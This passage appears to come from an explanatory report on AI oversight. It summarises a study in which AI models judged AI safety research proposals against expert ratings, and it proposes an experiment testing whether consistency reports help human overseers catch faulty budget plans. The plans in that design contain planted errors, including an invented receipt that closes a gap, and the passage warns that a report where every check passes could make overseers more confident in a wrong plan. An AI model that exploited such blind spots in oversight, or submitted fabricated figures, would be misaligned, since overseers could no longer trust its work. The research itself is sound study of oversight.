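Some parts of a plan remain matters of judgement, and an overseer might hope to leave them to an AI reviewer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

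Before the discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues from another pair only 53% of the time. After it, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers said they held strongly. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

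The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Because there were so few pairs of proposals, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the best models at general agent tasks, scored near chance. Almost all the models' scores were within two standard deviations of chance.

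The human figure is also approximate. It estimates how often the labels would match if a different researcher scored each proposal. When Baig and colleagues used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but just 50 of the 92 pairs had such a researcher.

More importantly, the test measures agreement with experts, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. It also leaves out pairs on which experts were unsure or nearly tied. Many judgements in a city's plan are like this, such as whether experience from a richer city applies.

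The finance director therefore has good reason to take the four judgements in the clinic plan to human experts before taking them to a model. She should let the experts discuss the judgements after recording their separate views, because discussion can expose a simple misreading, even though it didn't make Carro and colleagues' participants more accurate.

### An experiment on consistency audits

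None of these experiments gave overseers the results of consistency checks on a plan with linked parts. Carro, Recchia, Elasky and their colleagues asked for verdicts on single statements or answers. Judges in the study by Baig and colleagues compared whole proposals, but nobody told them whether the parts of each proposal agreed. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had multi-step plans, but no list of the checks each plan had passed or failed. The participants who caught the chatbot's contradictions had to find them themselves.

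A direct test could use budgets like the clinic plan, with overseers who approve budgets for a living. Researchers would randomly assign the overseers to four groups and give each group the same amount of time.

| Group | What each overseer receives |
|---|---|
| Plan only | The plan and its source documents |
| Consistency report | The same, with a list of the checks that passed and failed |
| Spot checks | The same as the first group, with the true values of ten components drawn at random |
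| Both | The report and the ten true values |

Most of the plans should be sound, because people behave differently when they expect the advisor to be right. The rest should each contain one kind of error, such as a slip in one year's pay, a wrong wage that runs through the whole budget, or an invented receipt that closes a gap. The researchers would record how often each group approved the sound plans and rejected each kind of faulty plan, and how confident people were. They would also compare every group with a policy of approving everything.

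The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of faulty plans that overseers reject, the researchers would need about 150 independent judgements of faulty plans in each group. To detect a rise to 70%, they would need about 350. If each person judges several plans, they would need more judgements, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

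A consistency report would almost certainly help people find the slip, since it would point to the total that doesn't add up. Its effect on whether they catch the wrong wage is much harder to predict, because every identity in the report would hold, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers after a check of their own. The most informative experiment would therefore compare overseers who see the wrong wage with a report that every check has passed to overseers who see the same plan with no report. If the first group approves the plan more often, the report has made them worse at catching this kind of error.
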